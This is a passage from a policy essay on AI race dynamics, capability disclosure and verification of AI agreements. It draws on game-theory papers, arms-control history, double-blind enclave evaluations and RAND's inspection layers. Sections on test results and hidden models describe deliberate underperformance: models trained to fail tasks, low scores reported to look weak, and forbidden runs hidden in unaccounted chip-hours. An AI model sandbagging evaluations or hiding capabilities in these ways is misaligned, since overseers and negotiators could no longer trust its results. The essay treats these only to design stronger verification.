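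Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, averaged over capabilities, the race is safer when the states know each other's capability than when each knows only its own, except when decisiveness is high. In their main example, with enmity 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, the exception begins when decisiveness (m) is about 6. Below that point, states that know they are close in capability have little reason to cut corners, because doing so improves their chances of winning only slightly. A weak state that does not know its rival's capability keeps taking risks, and it wins more often because luck plays a larger part in the race.

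Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. If decisiveness (m) is 6, a state that gives up a tenth of full safety against an equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 65%. AI executives would probably disagree about whether skipping a tenth of their safety work would gain them more or less than that. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end of the race or when a new technology improves on an existing one. If each new AI model is mostly a larger version of the last, the race could already be fairly decisive.

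In a forum post about the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager concluded that disclosure seems beneficial at least in the early, uncertain stages. They also warned readers not to rely too much on any single model, including their own. Taken at face value, the result suggests that a developer should be open early and become secretive towards the end. Bostrom considered the same schedule, and it has the same weakness here, which is that rivals would expect the change.

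In one of the paper's historical cases, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's production of long-range missiles in the late 1950s, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the American total had passed 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible disclosure of the real Soviet numbers might have prevented this build-up.

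The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 is their example of the opposite effect. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority, but he sped it up after Sputnik showed how far the Soviet Union had got, and the first American satellite was launched four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built its nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s and did not set off a race with its rivals.

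These cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it. One case was chosen for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information, and each has other explanations. South Africa's rivals, for example, might have been unable to build a bomb even if they had known about the programme.

### When developers can slow down and react

In both of these models, each competitor chooses only once. A pacing agreement depends on the parties being able to change speed, because each slows down on the understanding that it will speed up again if the other cheats. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written after the heads of several AI companies had called for pacing that September, models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and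 institutions, advances at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is beyond the threshold, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two patterns. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader lets it unless safety has fallen too far behind. Once the two firms are level at the threshold, both advance at the same speed as safety. A pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by being the only one to abandon it.

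In the simplest version, the rate of risk beyond the threshold is constant. Suppose safety advances at speed 0.5, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. When both firms race instead of pacing, each moves 0.5 faster, so its profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If the risk rate is below 0.5, the extra growth outweighs the danger, and the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing.

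A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more, because it loses 0.5 × 2 = 1 in growth and does not slow its rival. If the risk rate is above 1, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never slows, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. If the risk rate is between 0.5 and 1, pacing and permanent racing are both equilibria. Both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race does best by racing too.

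In this middle range, it matters what firms can see of each other, because each firm paces only if it expects its rival to notice cheating and respond. A deployment lag, the time between a developer's gaining a capability internally and rivals' being able to observe it, weakens that threat. Suppose safety advances at speed 0.5, a defector races at speed 1, and the lag is half a year. The defector builds a lead of (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25 before its rival sees anything. The rival then starts racing, but it has the same top speed, so it never closes the gap. At the rates above, the defector earns 28% more profit with this lead than it would if the two firms were level, until a disaster ends its profits.

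Whether this is worth the risk depends on how dangerous racing is. If firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, as in the paper's illustrations, and the risk rate is a constant 0.8, they can sustain pacing only if the lag is shorter than about 0.35. At a risk rate of 0.9, they can sustain it with lags of up to about 0.61. If time is measured in years, a half-year lag would prevent pacing at the lower risk rate but not at the higher one. Firms cannot sustain pacing with even the shortest lag if racing is safe enough, but they can sustain it with any lag if racing is very dangerous.

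The model gives good reason to think that shorter lags help pacing, but its figures are not forecasts, and negotiators cannot use them to judge whether six months is too long. A discount rate of 3 a year would mean that firms care very little about profits even one year away. If every rate in the example, including the risk, were a tenth as large, the longest lag that pacing could survive would be ten times as long.

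Hidden systems may also matter more than they do in the model. Fudenberg and Koh assume that an internal system earns nothing and poses no danger until its developer deploys it. But a laboratory can use an unreleased system to speed up its research, in which case half a year of secrecy would hide a lead of more than 0.25. Such a system could also cause harm before rivals knew it existed.

Developers could shorten the lag by revealing their internal progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh mention an evaluator, such as METR, who works inside the company. In their two-firm model, the evaluator would only need to report to the other firm.

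### How quickly a stop has to become visible

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, examines how the speed of detection affects a race between two firms that can stop developing but can never restart. A firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground, and the danger continues because its rival is still advancing. If the delay is too long on average, neither firm wants to stop first, and the race can continue to certain disaster. In the paper's numerical example, this happens when the average delay exceeds 15 units of time.

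If detection is fast enough, the firms stop in every equilibrium. They may still go somewhat too far, since each would like the other to stop first. But the gain from holding out lasts only as long as the detection delay, so under some further conditions the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to that delay.

Faster detection can also do harm when the firms distrust each other. Suppose each firm fears that its rival will never stop. Each can either stop on trust at an agreed moment or keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. When detection is quick, a firm loses little by waiting for proof, but if both firms wait, neither stops. In the paper's example, firms that see only about an 8% chance that the rival is willing to stop can still stop together if the average detection delay is longer than about 2.3 units. If the delay is between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every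 equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below 0.56 units, a willing firm does better by stopping first, because a willing rival will follow almost at once.

So a partial improvement in monitoring could leave two hostile parties worse off, though only within a narrow range. In the same example, faster detection only helps once each firm sees more than about a 12% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Governments that have agreed to negotiate a limit presumably trust each other more than that.

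In this earlier paper, a firm also learns a different kind of information: it learns that its rival has stopped, and does not need test scores. Parties to a pacing agreement might get much of the benefit by proving that a training run has ended, while disclosing little about what the resulting model can do.

### Assumptions that could change the answer

In the two models without reaction, each competitor's capability is fixed, and learning about a rival does not improve it. The models therefore leave out the central argument for withholding, that disclosure helps rivals catch up. Under the formula for the leader's safety, enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.4 give a safety of 0.8. If the laggard learns enough from the disclosure to halve the gap, the leader's safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 60%. Disclosing an elicitation method could plausibly have this effect for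 some skills, while disclosing only a score could do so only if it led the rival to spend more.

In the models, capability is also a single number that competitors learn exactly. In the invented case, a foreign laboratory that hears of thirty flaws out of forty, and whose own model finds twenty-eight, learns only that the two models are close at one task under one set of test conditions. It does not learn who will have the more powerful system next year, and it may read far too much into the similarity. In all the models, whatever a competitor learns is true, but real negotiators may have to deal with false or unverifiable reports.

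Competitors in these models do not choose whether to disclose their capabilities, which Emery-Xu and colleagues list as a gap for later research. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) studies that choice in commercial races that carry no risk of disaster. Two firms compete to finish a product, and either may discover a technology that speeds up the work. A firm that makes the discovery can patent it and sell a licence to its rival, or it can keep it secret.

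Disclosing a discovery has a drawback, because the rival can react to it. In some cases, the rival's best response is to abandon its own research and rush out a product with the old technology. Having this option strengthens its bargaining position when the two firms negotiate over the licence. Kim and Poggi found that firms conceal their discoveries when the prize for winning is very large and the law strongly protects firms that were already using a technology before someone else patented it. This result applies only loosely to AI, because a patent reveals the technology itself and a test score does not. But it suggests that developers will be least willing to volunteer information when they think the stakes are highest. Meirowitz and Sartori's model of states that arm in secret has a similar implication. So if mutual knowledge makes a race safer, the parties may need an agreement to achieve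 it.

An agreement can change how knowing a rival's capability affects safety. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added to the model of Armstrong and colleagues a pledge that whoever wins the race will give a fixed share of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing is then less bad for a firm, which has an effect like lowering enmity. If firms value the donations as highly as their own profits, a pledge of half the winnings halves the enmity. With an initial enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, this would raise the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4. A pledge of 80% would lower the enmity to 0.1 and make full safety worthwhile, even in this close race.

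Bova and colleagues also found that firms rarely want to leave such a pledge once they learn each other's capabilities, and that more information often makes them keener to join. Discovering that a race is close might then lead firms to seek an agreement instead of cutting corners. This depends largely on whether the winner would honour the pledge, since a company with a very powerful AI might be able to obstruct the courts meant to enforce it.

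Real races also have more than two competitors. Only Armstrong and colleagues calculate the risk for larger numbers. With enmity 1 and a maximum capability of 3, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 30% to 54% when everyone knows everyone's capability, and from 15% to 50% when each team knows only its own. The gap between the two conditions therefore shrinks from 15 percentage points to 4. Fudenberg and Koh note that when firms can observe each other perfectly, their limit on how far the race goes also holds with more than two firms, but they analyse delays only for two. With several firms, a secret defector might be harder to identify, and punishing it by racing would endanger the firms that had kept their word.

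### Rivals knowing and everyone knowing

Game theorists call information "public" when every player knows it. The only players in the models are the competitors, with no attackers, voters, investors, outside critics or companies that might still join the race. A test result that all the rivals share in confidence therefore counts as public information, just as a published result would.

| What a laboratory does with its result | Who learns it | How the models classify it |
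|---|---|---|
| Keeps it secret, and so do its rivals | Nobody outside | Private information |
| Tells only its own government | One government | Private information, unless the government passes it to a rival |
| Tells a rival and learns nothing in return | One rival | Not covered |
| Exchanges results in confidence with every rival | All rivals and nobody else | Public information |
| Publishes it, and so do its rivals | Everyone | Public information |

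The one-sided case matters because a laboratory often has to decide what to reveal before it knows whether its rival will do the same. The models cannot show whether it is wise to disclose first, because the competitors in them always have the same kind of knowledge about each other.

When mutual knowledge makes a race safer, the finding supports a confidential exchange and publication equally. The choice between them depends on what third parties would do with the information, which the formulas can help estimate only roughly. Suppose publication persuades three new companies to join a race between two. In the five-team example above, the risk with mutual knowledge was 54% instead of 30%, so the newcomers would do more harm than the two original rivals could avoid by hiding their results from each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues take the number of competitors as given and suggest that later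 models should let states decide whether to enter.

Publication could also make the race safer if it led voters to demand laws that make companies pay for the harm a disaster does to society. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that firms count a disaster only as the end of their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would pace more readily if they also counted that harm. If such laws raised a firm's loss from a disaster to 1.5 times its lost profits, a risk rate of 0.4 would affect its decisions as much as a rate of 0.6 would without them. In the example with constant risk, this would be enough to let the firms sustain pacing, which they otherwise could not.

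Historical cases seldom separate the effects of a government learning about a rival's capability from the effects of its public learning the same thing. Sputnik was public knowledge, so the American response cannot show whether Eisenhower was reacting to the Soviet programme or to alarm among his own citizens. A private message from Moscow announcing the same achievement might have produced a calmer response if he was reacting to public alarm, but it would have started the same race if he was reacting to the Soviet lead itself.

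If the hypothetical laboratory and its foreign rival exchanged results confidentially, they would gain whatever safety mutual knowledge provides in the models, as long as each side can believe the other and nobody else has entered the race. Arguments for also publishing the results, or for telling the public nothing, therefore need a reason that involves other people. Christiano's argument about governments and Kantrowitz's about outside critics are reasons to publish, while a reason for secrecy could be that attackers and new competitors would read the results.

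## Whether a confidential disclosure can be believed

Real negotiators, unlike the competitors in the racing models, can mislead each other and often have reason to. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon used this to explain why states fight wars that leave both worse off. In his example, two states dispute $100, and a war would cost each $20. If each is certain it would win, each expects $80 from a war and won't accept less, so no division of the money satisfies both. They could avoid the war by pooling what they know about their forces, because they would then agree on who was likely to win. But each also wants a good share of the money, which gives it a reason to mislead the other. A weak state can exaggerate its strength to win concessions, while a strong state may hide its strength if the enemy could use the information to prepare.

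Fearon showed that a statement usually conveys no information if the speaker loses nothing by making it. If a government would accept a tighter limit on its own laboratories whenever a rival claimed to have a powerful model, the rival would make the claim whether or not it had one, and the government would learn nothing. Fearon allows an exception when the same parties deal with each other so often that a reputation is worth protecting. Laboratories that exchanged results every month might meet that condition, but governments meeting for the first time would not.

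Giving proof can also be dangerous. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. Fearon points out that Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply announced this, and that a convincing account of how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

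The invented laboratory faces the same difficulty. A list of the thirty flaws would convince its foreign rival, but the rival could then exploit them. Showing only a few flaws that maintainers have already repaired would be safer but less convincing, because skilled people might have found those without a model.

### What a test result proves

Tests catch exaggeration more easily than concealment. Developers usually exaggerate a model's ability by training it on the test questions, deliberately or by accident. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) mentions that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest but none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the old answers. A developer can also test many versions of a model and report only the best result. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing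 and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that one leading laboratory tried 27 private versions on a public leaderboard before publishing the top scorer.

Testing the model on new questions solves most of this problem. If the foreign rival picked forty programs that the laboratory had never seen, and the model found the flaws in thirty of them while the rival's experts watched, the experts could conclude that the model was at least that good. They would only have to rule out secret help from people or other software.

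A low score proves much less. If the invented laboratory wanted to look weak, it could report only the six flaws its model found in one attempt without a hint, and truthfully call this a test result. It could also leave the safeguards on, withhold useful tools, or train the model to fail at certain tasks. Even an honest low score shows only that the capability did not appear under those conditions, and somebody may later find a better way to elicit it.

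Outsiders can reduce but not remove this doubt by doing the elicitation themselves, with the safeguards off and a large computing budget. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the science of evaluation is so immature that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify, even if engineers solve all the security problems. This is a problem for a pacing agreement, because the parties mainly want to know that nobody has secretly gone past the limit.

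### Public statements and private messages

Fearon's solution to worthless statements is for a state to do things that a bluffing state would be less willing to do, such as building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances or stationing forces abroad. It can also speak in public. Fearon had argued in a 1994 article that voters and other domestic audiences punish a leader who makes a public threat and then retreats, a punishment political scientists call "audience costs". Leaders therefore have a reason not to make public threats they don't mean, and the other side can take public threats more seriously.

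The evidence for audience costs is mixed. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary* reports a survey experiment in which 1,404 people in the United States recognised that a foreign leader would face such costs, and thought this equally true of democracies and dictatorships. This suggests that Chinese and American leaders could both commit themselves by speaking publicly, although the participants were not negotiators. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* describes a continuing dispute about how much audiences punish leaders for backing down and how to measure it.

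Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, pointed out that the leader who receives a threat has a domestic audience too. Giving way to a public threat looks weak at home, so a leader may resist even a threat he believes. A private threat is less credible but easier to give way to, and Kurizaki's model shows that it can be just as effective as a fully credible public threat. He illustrates this with the dispute over Alaska's boundary. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, describes the motive for making threats privately as a wish not to arouse public feeling in the threatened state.

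A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a less credible message can work better. Country A tells country B that it has a powerful model and will deploy it unless B accepts a cap on training. If B accepts, it loses 25 points. If B refuses, it loses 50 points if the claim is true and none if it is false.

| How A makes the claim | Chance B gives to its being true | Expected cost to B of refusing | Cost to B of accepting | B's choice |
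|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly | 90% | 45 | 50 (25, plus 25 for giving way in front of its own citizens) | Refuses |
| Privately | 60% | 30 | 25 | Accepts |

Evidence from a real crisis also suggests that private messages are more persuasive than public ones. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018) used machine learning to analyse more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963. It found that private Soviet statements changed the White House's view of Soviet resolve more than public statements did, perhaps because they were more precise. Actions changed it more than either kind of statement. The study covers a single crisis between governments that had dealt with each other for years, so new negotiating partners may find private messages less persuasive.

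All this research concerns threats, which reveal what a leader is willing to do. It applies well to a promise to pause development, since voters can see whether a government kept it. It applies less well to a claim about what an unreleased model can do, because audiences can punish a false claim only if they learn it is false, and the public can't try an unreleased model.

One advantage of publishing a claim is that the laboratory's own employees will read it, and some of them will know if it is untrue. A confidential message may reach nobody who could contradict it. A laboratory could get some of the same benefit by letting the staff who ran the tests read the message before it goes to the rival, and by giving them a protected way to object.

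### How much an inspector can see

If neither public nor private statements are enough, the parties need verification, a way to check claims without relying on each other's word. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the information that inspections reveal. An inspection has to show that a state is complying without revealing so much that the other side could use the information to attack or outcompete it, and sometimes no inspection can do both.

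In their model, a state has promised not to build a weapon but could try to build it in secret. If we leave out the discounting of future payoffs, the state can be kept to its promise only if:

[s + d × (1 − s)] × V ≥ (s × G) − c

- *s* is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds within a given period.
- *d* is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- *V* is the most that the agreement can offer the state, compared with what it would get if the agreement collapsed.
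- *G* is what it would gain by having the weapon, again compared with a collapse.
- *c* is the cost of the attempt.

Suppose *V* is 10, *G* is 100 and *c* is 2. If a secret attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding in each period, inspectors need at least a 26% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 10%, they need at least a 78% chance of detection. Suppose also that inspections good enough to detect more than 60% of attempts would reveal so many military secrets that the inspecting state would rather exploit them than keep the agreement. The two states could still agree on the slower weapon, with its 5% chance of success, but not on the faster one, with its 10% chance. Rapid progress in AI would make agreement harder in the same way.

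A laboratory that turns inspectors away may be protecting its trade secrets rather than hiding a model, but its rival cannot tell the difference. The same problem arose in Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, it feared that the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the rest of the world, and this failure contributed to the 2003 war.

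Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would reveal its weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Their cases show that this problem is common, although domestic politics and other causes also contributed to some of the failures.

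The same conflict affects three things that an AI inspector might want to examine:

- **Model weights.** An inspector who had the weights could test the model thoroughly, but could also run it, copy it or let a thief get hold of it. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a readable copy of a leading model's weights in order to keep a benchmark secret.
- **Evaluation tasks.** Here the inspector is the one with something to hide. A government that wanted to know whether a foreign model could break into its military software would have to reveal some of that software. A developer that saw the questions could also train its model to pass them, or to fail them.
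- **Data centres.** Large data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors can count chips without reading what is on them. To find out what the chips are computing, they need much closer access, which could reveal training methods, customers' data and the best places to sabotage the site.

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian sites that hold few other secrets. Governments could apply this to AI by keeping large training runs away from military work, but this would be difficult because the same chips and models serve both civilian and military purposes. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that general arms control for AI is unlikely to succeed, partly because these uses are so hard to separate. It suggests that a narrower agreement on developing artificial superintelligence has better prospects and could succeed even if inspections struck an imperfect balance.

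Even if verification let two governments believe everything they told each other about their present models, each could still expect the other to break an agreement next year. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's work to superintelligence and argues that this distrust between states is an even greater danger than hidden information.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind test

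Engineers have tried to let each side check the other's claims without seeing its secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a test of a Google DeepMind model in which Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the weights. Google's partners were the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the software developer OpenMined, the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and AVERI, a research institute that works on checking claims about AI.

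The test ran in a secure enclave, a computing environment whose memory is encrypted so that even the company that owns the machine cannot read it. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses this key to sign a "hash", a short code calculated from all the software running in the enclave. If anyone changes the software, the hash changes. In a check called attestation, each side can compare the signed hash with the one it expects before sending anything secret.

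Trask and colleagues illustrate the idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a program, check that the enclave is running it, and each upload a balance. The program outputs who is richer, deletes the balances and shuts down. Two laboratories could use the same method to find out which had the higher test score, or whether the gap exceeded an agreed amount. This could partly replace the trusted neutral body that Bostrom suggested. But the enclave cannot verify that a millionaire has entered the right balance or that a laboratory has uploaded its best model.

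A double-blind test has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model, while the evaluator prepares the questions and the code for scoring.
2. One side rents the enclave and starts it. This side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each side asks for the signed hash and checks it.
4. If necessary, each side provides a dummy version of its model or test, so that the other can write compatible code.
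5. Both sides upload their real material in encrypted form. They may black out parts of their code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. A separate program confirms that the blacked-out parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side they have chosen, or to both.

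The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is small and was well behind the best systems by August 2026. AVERI tested it with questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers. The Singapore institute ran a separate test on harmful content in a local context.

Such a test gives good evidence that the developer had not trained the model on the questions and that the answers came from the software in the enclave. The developer may still have a stronger model, and the evaluator may not have brought out this model's best performance. Trask and colleagues report no score, so the pilot demonstrates a method but provides no new information about Gemini. They work for Google and its partners, so their paper is a participants' account.

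The evaluators still had to trust several parts of the system. Google could not rewrite all its code with openly available components, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published source code. The design relies on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not conspiring against the user, but here Google was both the cloud company and the developer of the model. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. AVERI accepted these conditions from a partner, but a rival government probably would not.

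A neutral cloud company would remove part of the problem, but the chips would still come from Intel and Nvidia, so China would have to trust two American manufacturers. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against an attacker with the resources of a major state. Model size is also an obstacle, because the pilot used one Nvidia chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a model with a terabyte of weights would need at least 13 such chips just to hold them. Trask and colleagues say that encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work, and that legal agreements and code reviews now cause most of the delay.

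Attestation can also help show which model is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that the weights and code in a test match those in training or everyday use. Microsoft's Azure cloud already does something similar. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), it has a confidential service with a publicly verifiable policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions. A laboratory could use the same approach to prove that its customers use the model it submitted for testing, but not that its own researchers do.

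### Secret questions and evaluators inside the company

A rival has to trust the test as well as the model's answers. Truong and colleagues recommend that organisations keep the questions and answers secret but publish the test's design, including what it measures and the evidence that it does so. Their main precedent is the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Its publisher keeps the questions secret but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict college grades. Similarly, the US government publishes detailed results from its test of face-recognition software but keeps the test data secret, often even after the test is over.

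In a negotiation, both governments could agree on the test's design, including the number of attempts and the computing budget, and each could write half the questions so that neither could shape the whole test to favour its own laboratories. Unless the test ran in an enclave, each question would be safe to use only once, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can record whatever people type into it. Secret questions also do not stop a laboratory from deliberately performing badly. They work for the SAT partly because students want high scores, but a laboratory under a pacing agreement may want a low one.

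An evaluator who works inside the company has a better chance of noticing deliberate underperformance. Several leading companies have promised to admit such evaluators, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) takes up the question of how to make the results useful. An embedded evaluator could do at least four things that an outside tester cannot:

- Run the model with its safeguards off, try many elicitation methods and ask the company's engineers which work best.
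- Compare the official results with the results that staff see in their daily work.
- Find out which model the company's own researchers use, and test that one.
- Compare the list of declared models with training records and spending on chips.

The evaluator could then send the rival a short report, for example that the company has no model much stronger than the one it declared, without revealing any methods. The rival would have to trust the evaluator instead of the company. That may be easier, but an evaluator knows only what it can learn from the company's systems and staff, and may hesitate to criticise a company that can withdraw access. Both sides could jointly approve the evaluators and agree to treat any withdrawal of access as a warning sign. A government would still find it hard to let experts chosen by a rival work in a laboratory that also builds military systems.

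### Looking for a hidden model

Only a check on the developer's whole operation can address the possibility of a stronger model that it has not declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the task in two. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of AI chips are what the developer says they are, and that there are no undeclared uses. The paper proposes six layers of verification:

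| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | Technical problems remain, and the parties may not trust the supplier |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have approved intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need newly designed hardware |
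| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much computing took place, and inspectors repeat parts of the declared work | It probably needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations confidentially and have incentives to do so | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for contradictions between accounts | People may lie successfully |
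| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other's projects | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that a complete version of any one of the six layers could verify compliance, so a violator would have to defeat all of them. If each layer independently had an even chance of catching a violation, the violation would escape all six less than 2% of the time. With only three layers, it would escape 12.5% of the time. In practice the layers would tend to fail together, since a team loyal enough to produce no whistleblowers would probably also lie in interviews.

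Governments could introduce checks that rely on people sooner than any other kind. It will probably be possible to evade the hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress, and many of the devices do not yet exist. Baker and colleagues based their proposals on published research and 18 expert interviews, not on trials against people trying to cheat.

Inspectors could use the sensors to account for how the chips' time was spent. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, a total of 21.6 million chip-hours. Inspectors confirm that declared work used 20 million of these, leaving 1.6 million unexplained. If a forbidden training run would take 4 million, this data centre cannot have carried it out alone. But suppose better methods cut the required computing to a third within a year, the slowest rate in the estimates Barnett cites. The run would then take only about 1.3 million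 chip-hours and would fit into the unexplained part. Inspectors would have to account for more of the chips' time each year to offer the same assurance.

A developer could also spread the forbidden run across several sites, including undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards, because few companies make them and hidden data centres may be hard to find. Baker and colleagues designed their system to detect the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months. The system could miss a model that became much more capable through a modest amount of extra training or a new elicitation method that needed no training.

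The table lists the strongest check for each kind of claim a laboratory might make in confidence. Several of these checks need more cooperation than rival governments have shown.

| Claim | Strongest available check | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Our model scored thirty out of forty" | A double-blind test with new questions and a design that both sides have agreed | Code that nobody could inspect, or a dishonest cloud company or chip manufacturer, may have affected the result |
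| "Our model cannot do this" | Extensive testing by an embedded evaluator who can remove safeguards and retrain the model | The model may be underperforming, or somebody may later find a better elicitation method |
| "This is the model we use" | Attestation that the weights and code in the test match those in the working system | The laboratory may use another model elsewhere |
| "We have no stronger hidden model" | Embedded evaluators, staff interviews and protection for whistleblowers, combined with intelligence and chip records | A loyal team may be using undeclared chips, or may have improved a declared model with little computing power |

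## How confidential reporting to governments has worked

A developer that shares capability information in confidence will usually go to its own government first. That government can inspect the developer, punish it for lying and help fix the weaknesses a model exposes. Supporters of confidential disclosure assume that governments will keep these reports secret and act on them in time. Researchers published two designs for such reporting in 2024 and 2025, and in the summer of 2026 the United States built its own system, which only partly resembles them.

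### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to report AI capabilities that could do serious harm but also help with defence, such as skill at finding software flaws. They interviewed 66 experts and borrowed the basic idea from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and goes public only after the maker has had time to fix it.

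Finders, the people who discover a capability, may work for the developer, an outside evaluator, a university or a government. They report to a coordinator, preferably an office in the US government, which judges how serious each report is and passes the important ones to defenders. A defender is anyone who can reduce the harm, such as the agency responsible for a threatened industry, another AI company or a firm that makes synthetic DNA. The public is told last, to give defenders as much time as possible before attackers learn of the capability or obtain a model that has it.

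O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with a story much like the invented case. Partway through training, a company learns that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which alerts the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agency checks the test, finds the result alarming and informs the National Security Council, while the company tightens its own security. Government agencies and the company then use the model to find and repair flaws in several industries. A year later a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, with very little effect. The story assumes that the hostile state needs a full year to catch up and that the software's owners make the repairs.

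Companies had reasons not to report. A report might leak, exposing trade secrets or embarrassing the company. It might also reveal a crime. If a model works out nuclear secrets, the person who prompted it may have broken the laws on classified information, and a tester who makes a banned substance to check the model's recipe has committed a crime. In 2024, employees who wanted to warn the government had no whistleblower protection and no obvious office to contact. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people without a channel they trust may publish what they found, which also alerts attackers.

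The coordinator would need technical skill, secure systems and independence from companies and agencies. It should collect only what it needs to sort the reports. O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to make reporting compulsory. President Biden had already ordered developers in 2023 to report some test results to the Commerce Department. But his order relied on a law that governments had used only for limited surveys of the defence industry, so a court might have struck down the requirement.

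Many of the experts also complained that nobody had defined a dangerous capability precisely. Under a vague rule, some companies would report everything to avoid liability, which would overwhelm the coordinator. Others would keep quiet because they could not tell whether the law protected a particular report.

### What to share with allies

The second design, in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, covers sharing between allied institutes. It sorts information by whether it contains company secrets and whether a leak would help someone build or misuse a powerful model.

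| Recommendation | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for which models to test and how, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Forecasts, early research, detailed testing methods, results of pre-release tests once the model is out |
| Hold back from the group | Access to unreleased models, test results before release, weights and training secrets, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

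An institute might still share items from the last row with a single trusted ally. Institutes are cautious partly because companies unhappy with wider sharing could stop volunteering information.

In the invented case, allied institutes would learn immediately how the American testers choose programs and count attempts. They would learn about the thirty flaws only after release, when attackers could already be using the model against software in the allies' countries. The design protects the flow of information from developers, but it leaves most allies little time to prepare.

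### The order of June 2026

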